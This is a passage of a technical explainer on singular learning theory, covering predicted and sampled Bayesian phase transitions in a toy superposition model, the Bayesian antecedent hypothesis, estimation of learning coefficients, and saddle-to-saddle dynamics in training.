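Here, each learning coefficient λ is half the number of independent parameter directions that change the loss. Rotating the whole 6-gon does not change its loss, but the other 17 directions do, so λ = 17/2. In the 5-gon, the ignored feature's bias and the two components of its arrow can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7.

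The network contains ReLUs, but averaging over the inputs makes the loss analytic at many of the relevant critical points, though not at the 4-gons.

### The predicted and sampled crossings

The difference in loss between the 5-gon and the 6-gon is 0.02055, and the difference in λ is 1.5. With a standard normal prior, the squared parameter lengths add a constant of about 2.75. The crossing equation is then

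0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

and its solution is n ≈ 601.

To test this, Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets at each sample size. For each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 samples in total. They classified each sample by the number of corners of the smallest convex shape containing the arrows, and by the number of positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

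Counting corners can misclassify a sample, so the researchers also grouped similar samples and inspected members of each group. These inspections confirmed the change at 500, 700 and 1,000 data points. Below about 400, the posterior is spread out and many samples lie far from any known critical point, so the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the proportions in that range. The sampler fails with much larger datasets. In an example with n = 4,000, most chains started near a 5⁺-gon and rarely left, so the proportion of 6-gons depended mainly on where the chains started.

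### How much the agreement shows

The written description leaves a factor of two unresolved. The stated likelihood is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x, w)‖²), which makes the loss half the squared error, but the tabulated losses omit the factor of ½. According to the appendix, the sampler used the stated likelihood. If so, the difference in loss should be 0.01027, and the predicted crossing would be far outside the sampled range.

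| Difference in loss | Constant | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02055, as tabulated | 2.75 | 601 |
| 0.02055, as tabulated | 0 | 445 |
| 0.01027, with the half | 2.75 | 1,317 |
| 0.01027, with the half | 0 | 1,010 |

The code may have used a likelihood without the factor of 1/2, in which case 601 is the right figure to compare. The published description doesn't show whether it did.

The constant is also incomplete. It includes the prior density at each polygon but omits the curvature of the loss and the limited region in which the 5-gon's spare arrow and bias can move. If that region had a prior probability of 6%, for example, the 5-gon's free energy would rise by 2.8, which would cancel the constant and lower the prediction to about 445.

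Another effect works in the opposite direction. The 5-gon phase contains six kinds of 5-gon, one for each feature the network could ignore. They have equal expected loss but make different predictions, so the phase gains the √n advantage described earlier. In any dataset, the posterior puts more weight on the 5-gon that ignores whichever feature happens to appear less often or take smaller values.

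A normal approximation using the tabulated losses puts this advantage at about 5.6 units of free energy at n = 601. Adding it to the crossing equation would move the prediction to about n = 980.

The six kinds of 5-gon also violate the relatively finite variance condition, which Chen and colleagues assume holds within each phase. Aoyagi notes that this condition implies that all the best parameters give the same distribution.

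Some evidence suggests that the crossover is more gradual than the formula predicts. At n = 1,000, the tabulated losses and the constant of 2.75 give odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the 6-gon over the 5-gon, or roughly two 5-gons in 3,000 samples. Yet in the run Chen and colleagues show at this size, every chain visited phases other than the leading one, and the samples included a distinct group of 5-gons. Halving the loss difference would slow the crossover, and so would the advantage from ignoring a rare feature.

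The sampling is therefore good evidence that the posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at several hundred data points, as the trade-off between loss and complexity suggests. The close match with 601 is much weaker evidence, because an error of one unit of free energy would move the predicted crossing by about 55 data points, and several of the omitted terms could be larger than one unit.

### Four and five features

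Chen and colleagues repeated the test with fewer features. With four features, the 4-gon reconstructs every input perfectly. The theory predicts that the 4-gon has the most posterior probability at every sample size, and the samples match this prediction.

With five features, the theory predicts a transition from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and the samples show one. The predicted location is imprecise because the 4-gon lies where several formulas for the loss meet. The researchers list four values for its λ, from 4 to 5.5. Combined with the corresponding losses and prior constants, these values put the predicted transition between about 190 and 380 data points.

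The five-feature model also has a 4⁺-gon, whose loss is 0.01 lower than the 4-gon's. If its λ is higher by 1, as the listed values suggest, it doesn't overtake the 4-gon until about 650 data points. By then the 5-gon already holds most of the posterior, so the theory predicts that the 4⁺-gon never leads, and it never did in the samples.

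## Judging whether a jump in training is a Bayesian phase transition

Posterior sampling compares datasets of different sizes, while gradient training moves a single parameter vector through time, often on a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues also trained their toy model by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss on a small random batch. One set of runs used 1,000 data points in batches of 20 for 4,500 passes, or 225,000 updates. The posterior for those 1,000 points did not change during training, so no Bayesian phase transition took place.

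If every batch is fresh, n can stand for the number of examples seen so far. Elliott and colleagues use this to match training to Bayesian learning, setting n to the batch size times the number of steps. But the posterior covers all parameters at once, while SGD follows a path determined by the gradient and batch noise. In the AXRP interview, Murfet says that expecting training to resemble Bayesian learning is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". Carroll makes a limited claim in a reply to a critic: "What we can predict with the theory is why certain phase transitions happen". Carroll's examples are the small ReLU networks described earlier, in which the posterior moves as the true function changes.

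### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis conjectures that every dynamical transition in training has a matching Bayesian phase transition between the same two phases at some sample size. They define a dynamical transition as a move during training from the neighbourhood of one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, to the neighbourhood of another, with no third critical point in between.

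Under the conjecture, a jump in training implies a Bayesian transition, but not the reverse. Its proposers say that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation. A Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the phases are far apart or if a region of high loss separates them. The proposers confirmed the 5-gon to 6-gon transition by sampling the posterior, but it never appeared in their training runs. This doesn't refute the conjecture, but a jump in training between two phases whose free energies never cross would.

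Such a counterexample would be hard to find. Training usually lowers the loss, and if the loss falls, λ rises and the constants are equal, the crossing equation has a solution in practice. Apart from the constants, the hypothesis therefore requires only that λ be higher after the drop than before it. Many other measures of complexity would pass the same test, because a network that represents more of its data usually has fewer directions in which its parameters can vary freely. The hypothesis also allows the crossing to happen at any n, even one far from the size of the training set.

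Chen and colleagues derive a stricter condition in an appendix. If the transitions in a training run occur in the same order as their critical sample sizes, and the constants don't matter, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before. A run could fail this test even if λ rose at every drop in loss.

### Gradient runs in the toy model

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues started SGD close to a 4-gon, so that the runs would pass through high-loss critical points early. Fewer than ten of the 30 random seeds produced a dynamical transition. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

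The loss levelled off at values matching the critical points they had already classified: several variants of the 4-gon, the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon. In all eight transitions they list between these points, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. When they added the prior constants and plotted the free energies, the curves suggested a Bayesian antecedent for six of the eight. The other two were inconclusive because any crossing would lie at a small n, where slight errors in λ or the constants could create or remove it.

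The last two transitions in one chain, from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon and from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, meet the stricter condition. The table uses the published losses and prior constants, but the learning coefficient of the 4⁺-gon is an estimate.

| Transition in training | Loss saved | Rise in λ | Loss saved per unit of λ | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺-gon to 5-gon | 0.0354 | 2 | 0.0177 | 380 |
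| 5-gon to 5⁺-gon | 0.0069 | 1.5 | 0.0046 | 1,590 |

The second row also shows that a transition can involve almost none of the posterior. At n = 1,590, the same inputs put the free energy of the 6-gon about 19 units below that of either phase in the row. The 5-gon and 5⁺-gon therefore hold only about one part in 100 million of the posterior between them when they change places. No sampler would detect this transition, but it counts as an antecedent because the hypothesis accepts local transitions.

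The training run made this move with only 1,000 data points. At that size the calculation still favours the 5-gon over the 5⁺-gon by about 30 to 1, although the constants it omits could remove most of that margin. The 6-gon has the highest posterior probability, but the runs didn't reach it from the 5-gon. The posterior for the training set therefore doesn't explain where these runs went after they paused, although the critical points do explain where they paused.

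### Estimating λ at a training checkpoint

The sampling method described earlier estimates λ for the whole parameter space, so a training checkpoint needs a local version. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, describe the usual construction. They treat the surroundings of a checkpoint w* as a small Bayesian model of its own, with a prior proportional to exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²) that keeps samples close to w*. A sampler then explores the flattened posterior by taking gradient steps with added noise. With β = 1/log n as before, the estimate is

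λ̂(w*) = nβ × [average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)]

If many nearby parameters are almost as good as w*, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low.

The true λ is always positive, but Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates for some of the most degenerate 4-gons. Changing the sampler's step size corrected these estimates, but the researchers kept one setting for whole training runs because they couldn't predict which critical points a run would visit. They argue that the estimates still rank the critical points correctly.

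A deeper problem is that λ has a standard definition only at a local minimum. Levine notes that plateaus often lie near saddle points, from which the loss falls in some directions. The volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most the saddle's plus a tolerance doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance does, so there is no scaling exponent to serve as λ. The free energy formula for a phase also fails there, because the saddle isn't the lowest-loss point in its neighbourhood.

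The sampler still returns a number at a saddle. If the loss falls as ay² in one direction away from w*, the localising prior can keep the sampler near w* only when a is below γ/(2nβ). This is about 0.0035 for the toy-model runs, which used n = 1,000 and γ = 1. If a is larger, the sampler drifts downhill, and the result depends on how long it runs. The average loss can drop below the loss at w*, which makes the estimate negative. Levine suggests instead measuring the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and lists the matter as an open problem.

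Estimates can also be wrong in models whose λ is known. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained two-layer linear networks on 100-dimensional data with a bottleneck of width r, for which λ = 100r − r²/2. The curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², whose coefficients are about 13% and 14% too small. If both learning coefficients in the earlier invented example were 13% too low, the predicted crossing would move from 647 data points to about 550.

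For polynomials of degree d, Lakkapragada's estimates fell below the expected value of about d/2. Lakkapragada says this is because different coefficients can give the same function when the inputs are restricted to an interval, but two polynomials that agree on an interval must have the same coefficients. A more likely cause is that some changes in the coefficients barely alter the polynomial on that interval, and a sampler at finite n treats these nearly flat directions as flat. The datasets also had only 500 points, while the degree went up to 1,000.

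### Transformers and reinforcement learning

In the AXRP interview, Murfet describes a study of transformers with about three million parameters, whose training on text divided into four or five stages. Most of these stages are hard to see from the loss curve alone. Elliott and colleagues cite Hoogland et al. (2025) and Carroll et al. (2025) for transitions in which λ rises, in transformers trained on text or on synthetic regression problems. These networks are much closer to practical ones than the polygon model is. But a stage without a visible plateau is hard to match with a critical point, and a crossing can't be calculated without identifying two phases. Murfet considers it unclear whether phases matter in very large models.

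Elliott and colleagues studied a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained by policy gradient to move a mouse to cheese in a square room of 11 × 11 cells. In 60% of the main training episodes the cheese could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. The agent tended to pass through three phases. The table gives the estimated λ in 25 independently trained models.

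| Phase | Behaviour | Mean estimated λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2b | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At both transitions, regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) dropped sharply and the estimated λ jumped by a large amount compared with the spread between models. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings to maximise the share of runs with both transitions, so we can't tell from the 25 models how common the pattern is. At a higher discount rate, which penalises long routes less, agents trained with the same mix of episodes went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

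The reinforcement learning version of Watanabe's formula applies to a posterior that weights each policy by exp(−n × estimated regret). For the best policies, the main condition is that no possible sequence of moves scores better than the optimum. Phases 1 and 2b, the two plateaus that the agent leaves, are not optimal, so there the formula also needs a version of the relatively finite variance condition, which has to be checked case by case. The formula is therefore least certain to hold for these two phases. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between this posterior and SGD an open challenge.

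Within phase 3, the estimated λ slowly fell in every run, while the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD settling into simpler representations of the same behaviour. The antecedent hypothesis covers only moves between critical points, so the fall doesn't contradict it. But the posterior wouldn't drift this way as data accumulate. SGD reached the more complex representations first, whereas the posterior, constants aside, gives more weight to the smaller λ from the start when regret and behaviour are the same.

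Lakkapragada tested a claim about timing that isn't part of the antecedent hypothesis. By analogy with chemical reaction rates, the time a network takes to change phase should depend exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them "grokked", meaning that they first memorised the training examples and only later learned to answer new ones. The relationship had the expected direction but was weak. In 60 toy models of superposition, the direction of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. Neither result is much evidence for or against the theory, because reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states, and Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work.

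### Plateaus without a posterior

Saddle points can also explain plateaus and sudden drops, without involving a posterior. The gradient is small near a saddle point, so training slows down. It speeds up again as the parameters move downhill away from the saddle, and may then slow near the next one. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

The clearest case is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. Levine presents the exact solution that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found for suitably aligned initial weights. With two matrices, the network learns each singular value s of the input–output correlation matrix separately, and the learned strength a obeys

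τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a small value a₀, the strength reaches half of s after a time of (τ/2s) log(s/a₀ − 1).

With singular values of 1 and 0.5, τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of the larger value by time 3.5 and half of the smaller one by time 6.2, with a plateau in between. If a₀ is 0.000001 instead, the times become 6.9 and 13.1. The equation uses the expected loss, so the sample size doesn't appear in it. The timing depends on the initial weights, which have no effect on a posterior's critical sample size.

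Each drop in loss also raises the rank of the matrix that the network has learned. This account therefore also predicts that complexity rises as loss falls, so observing that pattern can't distinguish between the two accounts. Levine adds that Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved a similar result for a two-layer network whose target depends on only a few of its inputs. In that case, the wait before each stage depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once.

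Both accounts can be true. Chen and colleagues present the free energy formula as a possible theoretical basis for the idea that training adds complexity only when it has to. Whether λ rises at each step is still an open question even in the linear case, because the plateaus are saddles. Levine poses this as a problem for mathematicians.

### The posterior as an idealised model

Researchers in developmental interpretability generally accept that SGD isn't Bayesian. As *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* describes, they treat training as an idealised Bayesian process, derive predictions from singular learning theory, and test them in networks trained in the ordinary way. On this view, the lack of a theorem connecting SGD to Bayesian learning matters less than how well the predictions hold up.

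Besides a rise in λ, the theory predicts that the influence of one training example on another peaks when two phases each hold half the posterior probability. The influence can also change sign. The same study found such peaks and reversals in a deep linear network as it learned to distinguish plants from animals and then mammals from birds. Retraining the network with individual examples left out gave a similar pattern. But the researchers also derived the pattern from the exact equations for gradient training, so the Bayesian model isn't needed to explain it in this network.

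Hitchcock and colleagues trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on grids of occupied and empty cells in which a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top. Samples from the local posterior indicated that the network would learn about such paths more effectively from sparsely filled grids. When they retrained the network to test this, it learned faster on data weighted towards sparse grids and more slowly on data weighted towards dense grids. This is good evidence that the local posterior contains useful information about a network during training, but it doesn't test whether the Bayesian posterior shifts from one phase to another.

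*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match between trained networks and a posterior transition. It uses a large-network approximation, instead of Watanabe's formula, to calculate the posterior for a one-layer attention network that copies the previous token. With standard softmax attention, the most probable solution jumps at about 300 training sequences from attending to all tokens equally to copying. Posterior samples and networks trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, both showed the jump. Each network trained on a dataset of fixed size, so the result shows how the endpoint of training changes as the amount of data grows, but gives no direct evidence about a jump within one run.

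The distinction matters for the safety argument that Elliott and colleagues make. By the crossing equation, a policy that its designers don't want can hold most of the posterior if it is simple enough. In one of their runs, stopping early would have produced an agent that heads for the corner instead of the cheese. The agent needs more data if the Bayesian account explains that plateau, but more passes over the same data could be enough if the agent is just slow to leave a saddle. In the toy model of superposition, networks left plateaus without any new data.

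### Checks for a claimed case

To claim that a jump has a Bayesian antecedent, researchers should first show which two critical points it connects. A drop in the loss or a change in behaviour isn't enough to show this, since the network may pass a third critical point on the way. They should also establish whether the starting point is a local minimum or a saddle. If it is a saddle, the usual λ and free energy formula don't apply.

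The loss and λ then need to be measured before and after the jump, with the same sampler settings and data distribution. Repeating the estimate with different step sizes, run lengths and values of γ would show whether the rise in λ is larger than the error. Estimating λ for a model with a known λ and a similar number of parameters can reveal systematic bias.

One can calculate the critical sample size from these numbers, with a range that reflects the uncertainty in λ, the constants and the noise between datasets. If some values within that uncertainty give no crossing, the case is inconclusive, as it was for two of the eight transitions in the toy model. It also matters whether the two phases hold a noticeable share of the posterior at the crossing or a third phase dominates both.

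In small networks, researchers can sample the posterior on both sides of the predicted n. They should start chains in each phase and confirm that the chains move between the phases. This isn't feasible in large networks, so the claim has to rely on the calculation.

Comparing the rival accounts requires changing one thing at a time. With the data fixed, using smaller initial weights doesn't change the critical sample size, but it should delay the drops if saddle-to-saddle dynamics sets their timing. Training separate networks to convergence on datasets of increasing size, as Lavie and colleagues did, shows whether the final phase changes near the predicted critical sample size. If it does, the posterior helps explain which solution training reaches, even if the saddles determine when training reaches it.
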